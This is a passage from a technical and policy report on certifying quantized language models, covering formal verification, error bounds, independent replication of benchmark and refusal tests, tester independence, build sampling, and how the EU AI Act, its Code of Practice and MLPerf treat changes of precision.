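A proof has to specify the arithmetic as well as the weights. Many verification tools assume that a network calculates with exact real numbers, which no computer does. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) cites an experiment in which Jia and Rinard exploited even the small errors of ordinary floating-point arithmetic. They found inputs that fooled a network after a tool had proved the exact-arithmetic version robust.

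Giacobbe and colleagues measured how often such proofs fail after quantization. They compared the unrounded digit-reading network with versions at 6 to 10 bits on the same 244 images:

| Bits | Robust before rounding, vulnerable after | Vulnerable before rounding, robust after |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The 25% figure probably overstates the effect on robustness. The 6-bit network was only 73.4% accurate, and the published totals suggest that the researchers counted an image as vulnerable even if the network misclassified it unaltered. If so, most of the 25% would be ordinary errors. The 7-bit version is more informative because its accuracy of 91.8% was close to the original's 94.7%. The proof still failed for about one image in 15.

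Some images were robust at 7 bits but vulnerable at 9 and 10, so a proof at one precision doesn't cover builds at higher or lower precision.

### Why verification is hard

A common type of artificial neuron outputs its input when that input is positive, in which case the neuron is called active, and otherwise outputs zero. If the set of active neurons is fixed, linear equations describe the network, and a verifier can solve them quickly. But 96 such neurons have up to 2^96 combinations of active and inactive states, or about 8 × 10^28. Verification tools can rule out many combinations at once, but no known method is efficient for every network.

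Finding a failure in a network is an NP-complete problem. A proposed failure is easy to check by running the network, but in the worst case the time known methods need to find one grows exponentially with the network's size.

Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantized networks can be PSPACE-hard, which most computer scientists believe makes it harder than any problem in NP. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026), Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer argue that many readers have misunderstood this result. They attribute the extra difficulty to the language Henzinger and colleagues use to state the required property, since that language allows conditions on individual bits.

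The width of the numbers also seems to matter. Henzinger and colleagues' proof uses numbers 2^k bits wide, where k depends on the problem, so k = 30 would mean about a billion bits per number. Alsmann and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete in either language when the precision is fixed. Quantizing a network to 4 or 8 bits therefore doesn't put its verification in a harder complexity class, but verification is still difficult. These results apply to feedforward networks, which are simpler than language models.

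In practice, quantized networks can still be harder to verify because rounding turns smooth slopes into steps, and a neuron with a 6-bit output can have 64 steps. Methods that work well with straight lines become very slow on these steps, so Giacobbe and colleagues described every operation bit by bit and gave the result to a logic solver.

Their solver took a median of 18 minutes per image at 6 bits and almost nine hours at 10 bits. For a larger network with 2,238 neurons, it proved 99% of the tested images robust at 6 bits but ran out of time on every image at 7 bits or more. Henzinger and colleagues later cut the method's median time by a factor of more than 500 on a 6-bit network with 52,650 parameters. They settled every case when each pixel could change by one shade of grey, but only 56% when it could change by four.

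A verifier can return a proof, a counterexample or no answer within the time limit. A certificate should report all three, because leaving out the unanswered cases could make a build look more robust than it is.

### Bounds on quantization error

A certificate may claim that a build behaves like its baseline within a margin. The closest formal equivalent is a quantization error bound, which *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) defines as a limit on how far the quantized network's output can be from the original's for any input in a stated region.

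Word A's weights show how to calculate one. The original weights are 0.31, -0.12 and 0.70, and the rounded ones are 0.3, -0.1 and 0.7. Suppose each input can be anywhere between 0 and 1:

1. Rounding the first weight changes the score by between -0.01 and 0.
2. Rounding the second changes it by between 0 and 0.02, and rounding the third has no effect.
3. The total change is therefore between -0.01 and 0.02.
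4. If the software also rounds the score to the nearest 0.1, this adds an error of up to 0.05 in either direction, so the range becomes -0.06 to 0.07.
5. The verifier multiplies this range by the next layer's weights, adds that layer's rounding errors, and continues to the output.

The verifier has to track the difference between the networks directly. If it calculated only that each network's output lies between 0 and 1, it could prove only that the two outputs differ by at most 1, even if they were always identical.

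The final range is reliable but can be much wider than the true error, because it allows for the worst case at every step. If it is too wide to prove the required bound, Zhang and colleagues turn the question into an optimisation problem, which gives an exact answer if the computer finishes in time. In an example with two inputs and nine possible input pairs, the largest error was 0.067 when they rounded both weights and activations and 0.044 when they rounded only the weights.

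An error bound can also show that the model's choice stays the same. If quantization can move each score by at most 0.1, it can't overturn a lead of more than 0.2. It could still overturn a smaller one, so near-ties are the hardest cases to prove.

The ranges become less useful as networks get larger. Zhang and colleagues tried to prove 150 bounds for each of several digit-reading networks quantized to 4 bits. Without the optimisation step, they proved 88 for a network with about 80,000 parameters but only one for a network with about 4 million, even though quantization had lowered the larger network's accuracy by just 0.26 points. Some of the unproved bounds may have been false, and therefore impossible to prove.

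### From small networks to language models

Even the 4-million-parameter network is a thousandth the size of Qwen3-4B. A proof about a language model's whole answer would also have to cover every way an early token could affect later ones.

Le and Cao cite a method for much larger networks, LipNeXt (2026), whose developers say it extends robustness certificates to billion-parameter models. It belongs to a family of methods that limit how quickly a network's output can change as its input changes, usually by building the limit into the network's design. A certifier couldn't simply apply such a method to an existing language model.

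Verification software can also contain bugs. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) reports that tools in the field's annual competitions have repeatedly reached incorrect conclusions. The paper presents a solver for one-bit networks and a way to certify its answers, and describes a bug found in the solver during this work. A certifier should therefore prefer proofs that a separate program can check.

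Probabilistic methods offer a weaker guarantee. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) describes SimCert, which provides probabilistic certificates that a particular quantized or pruned network behaves similarly to the original. Such a certificate could support a claim that a build usually matches its baseline, but not a claim that a specified failure never occurs.

### Proofs on test images and on new ones

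A proof of local robustness covers only inputs close to one image. To describe a whole network, researchers count how many test images have a proof. That count depends on the choice of images, just as an accuracy score depends on the choice of questions.

Le and Cao trained ten digit-reading networks that differed only in their training seed. Their accuracy was almost identical, averaging 99.47% with a standard deviation of 0.06 points. But the number of images that the verifier proved robust to one size of pixel change varied widely, averaging 54 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 29. The verifier had only five minutes per image, so an image without a proof was not necessarily vulnerable.

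They then checked whether the networks with the most proofs on one set of images also had the most on another. For digits, the correlation was at least 0.966. For networks that detect frost in images of Mars, it ranged from 0.31 to 0.83, depending on the size of the pixel change. A correlation of 0.31 from only ten networks is very imprecise, but it gives no assurance that a network with many proofs on the test images will do as well on new ones.

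The paper also studies pruning, which removes weights from a network, but the ten networks compared here were neither pruned nor quantized. If a company picks the best of several quantized builds, the certifier should count proofs again on new images, the same precaution as with accuracy scores.

### Why refusal has no proof yet

Even with unlimited computing power, a certifier could not prove that a language model refuses all harmful requests, because nobody has defined this property precisely enough. A formal specification must state an exact condition for inputs and another for outputs, so that a proof can show that every input meeting the input condition produces an output meeting the output condition.

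Some social properties can meet this standard. Giacobbe and colleagues studied a small network that predicted students' mathematics scores from personal details. They calculated the most that its predictions could differ for two students who differed only in gender. This limit rose from 15 points at 10 bits to 22 at 6 bits, although the average error on test data hardly changed. They could prove these limits because gender was a separate entry in the input and the score was a number.

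Harmful requests have no such entry, and distance between inputs doesn't define them either. "How do I open my lock?" and "How do I open her lock?" differ by one word but may call for different answers. A request and its translation can mean the same thing without sharing a word. Whether an answer is harmful can also depend on who is asking and what they already know.

A refusal is just as hard to define. A rule that checks for "I cannot" is exact, but a model can write those words and then give the instructions anyway. A judge model could also provide an exact test if the certifier fixed its weights and settings, but the proof would then show only that the judge labels every answer a refusal, including any harmful answers it mislabels.

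A certifier can prove a much narrower claim by testing every case. Suppose a harmful request has 20 words, each with five approved synonyms, and an attacker may replace up to two of them. There are 4,851 possible versions, including the original. If the build runs deterministically and refuses all of them, and people confirm the refusals, the certifier has proved that the build refuses every request in this set under the tested settings. If the attacker replaces exactly ten words, there are about 1.8 trillion versions, and even those leave out every request with a different sentence structure.

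## Having someone independent repeat the tests

A company can run every check described so far on its own build, but its customers then have to trust that it made no mistakes and left out no bad results. An outsider can reduce the need for trust by repeating the work. However, "independently validated" could mean anything from checking the company's arithmetic to recreating the quantized model from the original weights.

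### Four ways to repeat a test

| What the outsider does | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss | What the outsider needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputes the statistics | Arithmetic mistakes, the wrong statistical test, models compared on different items | Mistakes in producing the outputs, or invented outputs | Per-item outputs from both models |
| Reruns the same tests | Invented or selectively reported scores, unrecorded settings, a file other than the one named | Faults in the items, prompt layout or scoring rule | Both models, the items, the software and suitable hardware |
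| Tests with new items and tools | Scoring faults, tuning to familiar items, failures the original tests didn't cover | Weaknesses that neither set of tests covers | Both models, or access to them through an API |
| Quantizes the source weights afresh | Undisclosed steps, tampering with the quantized file, a lucky draw of calibration texts | Faults already in the source weights | Source weights, quantization tool, settings and calibration data |

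Recomputing the statistics needs by far the fewest resources, since a laptop can do the arithmetic, but it can still find serious mistakes. Singh noticed that a function in his own software used the wrong critical value for an equivalence test. The error would have raised every required number of items by about 27% without making the results look wrong.

Recomputing also shows whether both models were tested on the same questions, which nobody could tell from the overall scores. In 36 of the 2,055 comparisons that Singh tried to assemble from public records, the baseline and the quantized model had no questions in common. The difference between their scores then reflects the different questions as well as any effect of quantization.

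An outsider who reruns a test shouldn't expect identical answers. When Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged model on other hardware or software, up to 2.8% of results flipped. On 10,000 items, that much variation would rarely move the score by more than about 0.3 points, so a larger gap between the company's score and the outsider's would need an explanation. Reasoning models vary more and would need a wider allowance.

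A rerun repeats any mistakes in the method. The strict scoring rule that rejected correct mathematics answers because of a dollar sign would reject them again. An outsider with different scoring software could find the fault, and new test items can show whether a result holds beyond the original prompts. If the new results differ from the old ones, the cause may be the new items rather than an error by the company, so the outsider should also run the new test on the baseline.

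An outsider can test the company's account of how it made the file by quantizing the original weights again. If the outsider's version does much worse, the company may have left out a step or happened to draw unusually good calibration texts. A gap of a few points does not prove dishonesty, because Singh's GPTQ versions of one small model differed by as much as 6.4 points on MMLU. For models released only in low precision, such as gpt-oss, an outsider can do this check only if the developer shares the higher-precision weights from training.

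Limited access also restricts the other checks. Bena and colleagues point out that traditional certification assumes the certifier can inspect the whole system. Some language models, such as StarCoder2, allow almost full inspection, but outsiders can only guess how OpenAI trained GPT-4. Without the developer's help, an outsider can only send requests to a closed model and read the answers.

### Singh's check of his own analysis

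Singh's survey of public test results shows why matching numbers are not enough. His protocol required a check before anyone quoted the results, so for ten comparisons he downloaded the raw files again and recalculated everything with new code based on the written protocol, not his original program. All 262 values matched exactly.

The calculations were right, but hundreds of comparisons were missing. The check exposed two faults:

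- If two models' latest runs had used different prompts, the protocol said to try earlier runs. The program gave up instead, so 11 pairs of models contributed nothing.
- A newer file format stored scores one level deeper than the program looked. It therefore recorded 583 comparisons as having no right-or-wrong scores. Singh had blamed the leaderboard's reporting for this and later retracted the remark.

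Repairing both faults raised the number of analysed comparisons by 44%, from 1,254 to 1,807. The program had dropped models that someone later retested, and popular models are more likely to be retested, so the missing comparisons were not a random sample. Restoring them raised the share of leaderboard comparisons with a detectable difference from 17.5% to 26.5%. The number of GSM8K questions needed for a 2-point margin rose from 750 to 1,184, so a certifier who had relied on the earlier figure would have used over a third too few.

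Singh's sample of ten included some comparisons that the program had excluded. If he had checked only the ones it had analysed, everything would probably have matched and he would have missed the gap. Rerunning the original program would have reproduced both faults. A certifier should therefore ask for a list of every run the company started and every item it dropped, and check some of these as well as the published results.

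Recalculation doesn't settle questions of interpretation. Singh also counted how many published equivalence claims were based on too few items, and his answer went from one to five, then four, then back to one. He got the higher counts by treating a source's measured difference as if it were a promised margin, and he withdrew them.

He published both versions of the data, so readers can see what changed. But he worked alone, and new code he wrote himself is weaker evidence than a check by someone who doesn't share his assumptions.

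### Two checks with the same blind spot

Using two reviewers helps only if they tend to make different mistakes. Singh had a language model extract the details of each published claim, then repeat this in a new session without access to the first results. He resolved the disagreements himself. Because both sessions used the same model, they probably misread sources in similar ways.

Singh's two sessions agreed on whether each of 11 sources had released per-item outputs, but he rightly declines to count this as agreement between independent reviewers. If each session misread 10% of sources and their mistakes were unrelated, both would misread the same source only 1% of the time. If they always made the same mistakes, both would misread the same 10%, and comparing them would reveal none of the errors.

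A later review of the full texts found that at least one error had got through, a quotation in Singh's table that appeared nowhere in its source. The extraction had turned a table entry, a recovery rate of 98.6%, into a sentence. Singh removed the claim. Outsiders can check each entry against its source, but they cannot repeat the extraction because Singh did not record the model's exact version or its prompts. He says his first improvement would be to have another person read a random selection of the sources without seeing the model's output.

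Safety testers who use two judge models face the same problem. If both models miss harm in unfinished answers, as Kaya's judge often did, they will give the same wrong verdicts.

### What makes a tester independent

An outside tester may still depend on the company for money, access or permission to publish. Recent proposals for outside evaluation mostly concern frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, but the same dependencies matter when someone tests a quantized build.

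A tester who relies on a company for future work has a reason to be lenient. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) considers how to separate the payer from the evaluator, and treats collecting the money and distributing it as separate questions. For example, companies could pay a fixed fee into a common fund and the certifier could assign the testers, so that a company couldn't replace a strict tester with a more lenient one.

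Professional and personal ties can bias evaluators, as money can. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that evaluators disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, as financial auditors must. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also cites the independence rules for financial auditors.

*IBIB* (2026), a comparison of eleven AI systems for businesses, shows how a tester can be independent in one respect and not in another. Iterate.ai, which employs the authors, paid the full $245.99 cost of running the models and accepted no free access or credits from the companies it tested. But Iterate.ai also sells business AI systems, and several of the systems it ranked came from competitors. The paper discloses this conflict, so readers can take it into account, but the conflict remains.

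The same paper usefully identifies each system it tested by its serving route, the particular service through which a customer reaches the model, as well as by the model's name. A report from a government institute or private laboratory would need to state the precision and the host before a certifier could apply it to a quantized build.

**Who chooses the tests.** A company that chooses the tests can pick ones its build passes, so the certifier should choose the items, margin and scoring rule. The certifier can still ask the company for technical advice, such as which chat template the model needs.

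A company that sees the test questions before quantizing its model could use them as calibration data, so that GPTQ or AWQ would round the weights in the way that does the least damage on those questions. The build would then perform better on the test than in ordinary use. Keeping some questions private prevents this, but readers can't check a private test, as *IBIB* acknowledges about its own. A certifier could publish a hash of the question file before testing and release the questions when it retires them. Anyone could then confirm that the certifier had not changed them after seeing the results.

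A tester's independence depends partly on whether they can publish bad results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe the models risk losing access or facing legal threats. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes agreeing on access before a review begins, so that a developer can't restrict it when evaluators find something worrying. It also proposes legal protection for evaluators.

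A company should be able to point out factual errors before publication, but not to block the report. The companies tested in *IBIB* had no such opportunity. A company that sees the report early can sometimes show that a low score comes from a serving bug, like the one that probably affected the 70B model. The certifier should also register each test when the company commissions it. Otherwise, a company could hire several testers and publish only the most favourable report.

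Even a fully independent tester may have no power to stop a release. Transformer's April 2026 commentary *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* complains that frontier companies still make the final decision on release. A certifier can at least refuse the certificate and publish its reasons.

### How rarely developers publish safety results

Outsiders often have no published safety result to repeat. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine large Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express, the firm found published, model-specific safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine were available by launch, so the other 22 came too late to inform the release decision.

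SemiAnalysis counted specific findings on topics such as harmful output, refusals, privacy or dangerous capabilities, but not general statements that a company had tested a model or trained it to be safe. It found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The companies may have tested many of those models privately, so the figures measure only what they published.

The firm also did not apply a flagship model's results to other sizes and versions in the same family. This strict rule lowers the count for a company that publishes one detailed report for a large family of models. SemiAnalysis warns against ranking companies by their percentages, partly because companies name and count versions differently. The strict rule is still right for a certificate that covers one exact build.

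The report has no comparable figures for American developers, so it can't show that Chinese companies publish less. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) put xAI and Meta in the same lower tier as Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, and found major gaps in what companies in this tier disclosed about risk assessment.

### Testing every build or sampling from a family

One model can have dozens of quantized builds. Nikolić and colleagues, for example, compared 41 builds of a single coding model. The tester has to run every test on each build but needs to run the baseline only once.

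The time and money needed to repeat a test depend on the kind of test. Running the models for *IBIB* cost about $22 per system. Moonshot's mathematics test takes about 15 hours on two large servers, so running it on 41 builds at that speed would take nearly 26 days. Expert labour is harder to scale. If red-teaming one build takes 200 hours, 41 builds would take 8,200 hours, or at least four years of full-time work for one person.

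The alternative is to group similar builds into a family, test some of them fully and certify the rest based on those results. This would save money and could lead to more testing overall. A volunteer who converts models in their spare time can't pay for a full evaluation of each file, and would probably release the files without a certificate if one were required. There is also some evidence that similar builds behave alike. For example, Kadadekar found small changes in refusal in GGUF builds at Q4_K_M and above.

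The same experiments show how easily a certifier could define a family too broadly. A certifier who treated all 4-bit builds of a model as one family and sampled only the GGUF files could have approved AWQ and GPTQ builds that had lost many of their refusals. Even builds made with the same method can differ, as Kaya's and Kadadekar's AWQ versions of Llama-3.2-3B did.

In Ferrara's tests, more compression did not reliably mean more bias, so testing only the lowest-precision build and assuming the others are better isn't safe either.

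Random sampling avoids that assumption, but it takes a large sample to rule out a few bad builds. Suppose a certifier picks builds at random from a family of 41 and all of them pass. If a full test always catches a faulty build, the numbers that could still be faulty, at 95% confidence, are:

| Builds tested, all passing | Most builds in the family that could still be faulty |
|---|---|
| 5 | 17 |
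| 10 | 9 |
| 20 | 4 |
| 26 | 2 |
| 39 | 0 |

A certifier who relies on sampling alone would have to test nearly every build in a family to rule out even one faulty build. Sampling can support a claim that most of the builds are sound, but a user who downloads one file wants to know whether that file is sound.

To justify certifying untested builds, the certifier would need evidence that the family's members really do behave alike:

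- The builds share the same source weights, quantization method, tool version, number formats and serving software.
- Full tests of several builds, including some with new calibration texts, show differences well within the margins for both accuracy and safety.
- The certifier has used these results to predict how other builds in the family would perform, then tested those builds and found the predictions correct.
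- The certifier chooses the sample at random after the company has made all the builds, so the company can't take extra care over the ones it expects to be tested.

No public study appears to provide this evidence for any family of quantized language models.

For now, the better compromise is for a certifier to run the automated tests of accuracy and refusal on every build and reserve expert red-teaming and large-scale human labelling for a sample. Automated tests easily find the worst failures. The seven nearly useless files in Ollama's library would fail a short programming test, but a random sample of ten from the 305 files would miss all seven about 79% of the time. If a sampled build fails a test that uses red-teaming or human labelling, the certifier should run that test on every other build in the family before certifying any of them.

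## What existing rules and standards ask for

Laws increasingly rely on AI evaluations. Ferrara cites the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and wants evaluations to name the configuration that people will use. Under the EU's rules, a developer has to judge whether a change to its model, such as quantization, is important enough for a new assessment. MLPerf Inference, an industry speed contest, instead requires every entry in its main division to pass an accuracy test with a numerical pass mark.

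The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out which models and companies the Commission thinks the AI Act covers. The Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) offers developers of the most powerful models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. MLPerf's *Submission Guidelines* summarises the main conditions of entry.

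| | What needs testing | Does a change of precision trigger a new test? | Is there a numerical pass mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's guidelines | They decide who has duties, not how to test | No, but a quantized version remains covered | No, only computing thresholds for coverage |
| Code of Practice | The relevant versions of a model | Only if it undermines the earlier safety justification | No, each developer sets its own limits |
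| MLPerf, closed division | The system as submitted | Every entry needs an accuracy test | Yes, 99% or 99.9% of the reference accuracy |

### Who is responsible for a quantized model in the EU

The AI Act's duties depend partly on how much computing was used to train a model. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains the thresholds. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with at least 10^23 arithmetic operations, generates language, images or video, and can do a wide range of tasks. Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, such as making large cyberattacks easier, and imposes stricter duties. The computing used to train the original model must be counted toward a quantized version's total.

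Without that last rule, almost anyone could take a model outside the law by rounding its weights. Suppose someone quantizes an 8-billion-parameter model with 128 calibration passages of 2,048 tokens, as Singh did. Running one token through a model takes about two operations per parameter, so the passages take 2 × 8 billion × 262,144, or about 4 × 10^15 operations. GPTQ adds some computation, but the total is still millions of times smaller than 10^23.

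A different calculation determines whether the person who quantized the model has any duties. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines presume such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a company that can't estimate the original amount should set the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other model.

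Post-training quantization falls far below these limits. A company using quantization-aware training would reach them only if it processed roughly a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

Sources differ on whether a modification below the one-third threshold could make the modifier a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they exceed that threshold. DLA Piper emphasises that the decision is case by case, and has seen fine-tuning materially change a model's capabilities with much less computing. A similar argument could apply to a very powerful model that lost its refusals when quantized, since the systemic risk might rise. But researchers have measured the largest losses of refusals in small models, which are unlikely to pose such a risk.

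These rules can cover a quantized model without making anyone clearly responsible for testing it. Suppose a developer tests a powerful model at 16 bits and publishes the weights. A volunteer converts them to 4 bits, and a hosting company offers that version to the public. The 4-bit version is still a general-purpose model, but neither the volunteer nor the host is likely to count as its provider. The developer has duties for the original but may never have seen the 4-bit version.

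The position is clearer when the developer makes the quantized version. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) proposed treating versions from the same developer and the same large training run as one model, unless a later modification used a great deal of computing. The developer would have to update its documentation for a new version and might have to do a new risk assessment. The Commission has since replaced this draft with final guidelines, which are also not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

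The Act has separate rules for AI systems, the complete products built around a model. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a change can move a system into a stricter risk category, for example when someone adapts an ordinary system for a high-risk use. Quantizing a hospital's general writing assistant would not by itself change its purpose, but using it to decide which patients to treat first could, even at the same precision.

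### When the Code of Practice requires a new assessment

The Code's safety chapter concerns only models with systemic risk, and the chairs who led its drafting call it a voluntary tool in a statement republished by the Future of Life Institute. The chapter doesn't mention quantization, but its definition of "model" covers different versions of the same model, such as those with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. A 4-bit version would fit the definition just as well. For risk assessment, the definition includes widely used versions, so a developer that serves most of its customers a 4-bit version should include that version in its assessment.

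Developers that sign the Code must update their safety report if they have reasonable grounds to think that the justification for accepting a model's risks has been "materially undermined", for example by a material change in the model's capabilities or tendencies. If they plan to make such a change deliberately, they must finish a full risk assessment before releasing it.

A developer can't know whether quantization has materially changed a model until it tests the quantized version. If it assumes that 4-bit quantization is harmless, it may see no grounds for an update and never test for damage. The European Commission's Code partly addresses this by requiring lighter evaluations, which can be automated, at trigger points that developers choose throughout a model's life. A developer could make every change of precision a trigger, then run a full assessment only if the lighter tests found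 a problem.

Quantization could also increase risk without changing the model's answers. The Code lists rapid inference (generating answers quickly) as a possible source of systemic risk because it lets people use a model on a larger scale. Even if a 4-bit version behaved exactly like the original, it could help an attacker who couldn't afford to run the original.

The Code has its own kind of equivalence test, which lets a developer treat one version as "similarly safe or safer" than another that it has already assessed. The new version has to meet three conditions:

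- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm.
- Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are no higher than the reference version's, "within a negligible margin of error".
- The developer knows of no difference, including in the model's tendencies or safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

The second condition guards against a model becoming better at something dangerous, such as writing malware, so a lower score counts in the model's favour, unlike in an ordinary accuracy requirement. A quantized version that had lost some accuracy would easily pass. If it also complied with many requests that the original refused, only the third condition would be likely to catch the problem, and only if the developer knew about the change or should have expected it. Since researchers have now published examples of such changes, a careful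 developer should test refusals before relying on this exemption.

The condition sets no numerical threshold for "negligible", so it has the same weakness as the published equivalence claims that Singh examined. This matters because a version that qualifies does not need an independent external evaluation.

The Code is stronger on how to carry out tests, requiring evaluations to be accurate, relevant to real use and reproducible. It suggests showing this with large enough samples, measures of statistical power, and repeated runs in different environments. These provisions cover much of what a certifier of a quantized model would want, but the Code sets no minimum number of test items and no common limit on harm. Each developer defines its own measurable risk levels and must add a safety margin for uncertainty.

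Two other provisions would make it hard for outsiders to find quantization damage. Developers' reports must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. With a 10% flip rate, five samples would contain no flips about 59% of the time, so the AI Office would need to ask for more to make a useful comparison. Developers must also give some outside evaluators access to the most capable version and the one with the fewest safeguards. If the most capable version is the 16-bit one, those evaluators may not get the 4-bit version that most customers use.

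### How MLPerf treats quantized models

MLPerf Inference measures how fast hardware and software can run standard AI models. Companies have a reason to quantize these models heavily, because doing so can make them faster. MLCommons, which organises the benchmark, therefore tests accuracy as well as speed.

The main contest is the closed division, in which everyone uses equivalent models so that the results are comparable. *Submission Guidelines* requires entrants to run both speed and accuracy tests in every required scenario. They may quantize the weights but not otherwise change them, and accuracy must be at least 99% or 99.9% of the reference model's, depending on the task. Most reference models use 32-bit numbers. Entrants run the accuracy test with the quantized model on the submitted system, so a company can't rely on someone else's results for the original model.

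The reference accuracy of ResNet-50, an image classifier, is 76.46%, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. The target is 99% of that, or 75.70%, which allows a loss of 0.76 percentage points. A model that outlines organs in medical scans has two targets, 99% and 99.9% of its reference score, which is 0.8633 on a scale from 0 to 1. The stricter target allows a drop of less than 0.001.

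NVIDIA says its 4-bit entries for Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B met MLPerf's targets in the April 2025 round. Miro Hodak, a co-chair of the MLPerf working group, told reporters that systems using much lower-precision formats could still meet the accuracy and quality targets (AIwire, 2025). The Llama 3.1 405B result is useful because that model is far larger than those in most academic studies of quantization.

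MLPerf results show that the entries did well enough on the benchmark's chosen tasks, but not that they kept all the original models' behaviour. According to MLCommons, one of the Llama 2 70B tests scores the wording of answers with ROUGE. Kadadekar's results show that quality scores of this kind are a poor guide to refusals, so an MLPerf result can't replace a safety test.

The closed division allows calibration but not retraining, according to Dell Technologies' account of an earlier round. The Next Platform reports that the organisers ruled out retraining because large companies that are good at it could raise a model's accuracy, then use the gain to run at lower precision and higher speed. This restriction keeps the contest fair, but certification doesn't need it. If quantization-aware training produces a safer and more accurate build, users benefit, and the certifier only has to test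 the result.

MLPerf also requires entrants to submit a description of their calibration a week before the main deadline. The contributor nvashutoshd (2025) proposed listing exactly what the calibration and quantization documents must contain, and members of the working group asked for separate requirements for the open division. The closed division's documents serve a similar purpose to a build record. *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022) lets auditors examine anything they find suspicious and requires them to document the entrant's responses.

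In the open division, companies can retrain or change the model and don't have to meet the accuracy target, but they must report the accuracy they achieved. A certification scheme could make the same distinction, letting a publisher with few resources disclose its results, or say that it has none, without claiming to have passed.

### What the 99% pass mark can establish

MLPerf tests ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has a standard validation set of 50,000 images. A contest can treat these images as a fixed test that is the same for every entrant, so the score needs no margin of error. A certificate usually has to support a broader claim about images that nobody has tested yet, so its score needs a margin of error to account for chance.

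Suppose quantization flips 4% of the results, an assumed figure. The table shows how reliably a test would sort good builds from bad ones if a build passed whenever its measured loss was no more than 0.76 points:

| Images tested | Standard error (points) | Chance that a build with a true loss of 1 point passes | Chance that a build with a true loss of 0.5 points fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 35% | 34% |
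| 5,000 | 0.28 | 20% | 17% |
| 50,000 | 0.09 | 0.4% | 0.2% |

With 1,000 images, the test would give the wrong result about a third of the time in both cases, but with all 50,000 it would rarely be wrong in either. The same pass mark can therefore be nearly meaningless or quite demanding, depending on the number of items.

Even with 50,000 images, barely passing would not prove that a build's true loss was within the limit, because the 90% interval for that loss would run from 0.62 to 0.91 points. To pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.76 points, a build would need a measured loss of at most 0.62 points, or an accuracy of at least 75.84%.

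A pass mark relative to the baseline is also stricter or looser depending on the baseline's accuracy. For ResNet-50, a 99% target allows about 3% more errors than the original makes. For a model that originally gets 94.4% of answers right, the same target allows 17% more errors. A model that scores only 10% on a very hard benchmark could lose only 0.1 points. At a 3% flip rate, Singh's formula would require about 185,000 items to show that a build met that limit, far more than most benchmarks contain.

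A 99% target would separate some good builds of the language models discussed earlier from poor ones. Cloudflare's 4-bit version of GLM-5.2 kept 99.1% of the FP8 version's accuracy on school mathematics and 99.9% on academic knowledge, so it would pass on both. Both 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that Helcig and colleagues compared would fall well short on MMLU-Pro.

### From a narrow component to a general model

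An accuracy target works best for a component with one well-defined job, such as finding the runway in images from an aircraft's camera. Engineers can specify the cameras, altitudes, weather and lighting the system has to work with, and define a correct answer, such as the position of the runway's edges to within a given distance. If they quantize the system to run on the aircraft's computer, they can test the final version under those conditions and compare its errors with a limit based on what the aircraft can safely tolerate.

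A certifier of a language model could copy part of this approach by testing the exact version that will run on the final hardware. The pass mark is harder to copy because users can ask a general language model about subjects as different as medicine and computer security, and the seriousness of a mistake varies with the question. The developer can't list every condition of use or define one measure of a correct answer.

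Engineers can also allow for the rest of the product when they set the limit, since a pilot or a second sensor might catch a mistake by the runway system. But the publisher of an open language model usually doesn't know whether a doctor will check the model's answers or an automated program will act on them immediately.

A certifier can simplify the problem by limiting the certificate to a particular use. For example, to certify a 4-bit model that sorts a company's incoming emails into five categories, it could set a limit for each kind of mistake and test the model on thousands of real emails. The certificate would not apply if the company later used the same model to answer customers' medical questions.

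### Whether the law should single out precision

Lawmakers could require whoever releases a model at a new precision to test it first. The main advantage is that this duty wouldn't depend on the company already suspecting a problem, whereas the duty under the EU's Code largely does. It could also cover volunteers and hosting companies whose modifications are too small to make them providers of a new model. A regulator could check the number formats in a published file more easily than decide whether a change was "material".

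A rule that required testing only when precision changed would miss many changes that matter just as much. It would not have covered the chat template fault that disrupted Kimi K2's tool calls on vLLM, yet it would have required tests of 8-bit builds with no measurable loss of accuracy. Companies might also come to think that only changes in precision need testing.

A precise legal trigger would be hard to write. Labels such as "4-bit" are approximate, and operators set the precision of the cache and the weights separately. A rule covering weights below 8 bits would miss an 8-bit cache, while a rule covering any change of precision could require a new test whenever an operator adjusted a setting. A duty triggered by conversion might not apply to natively 4-bit models such as gpt-oss.

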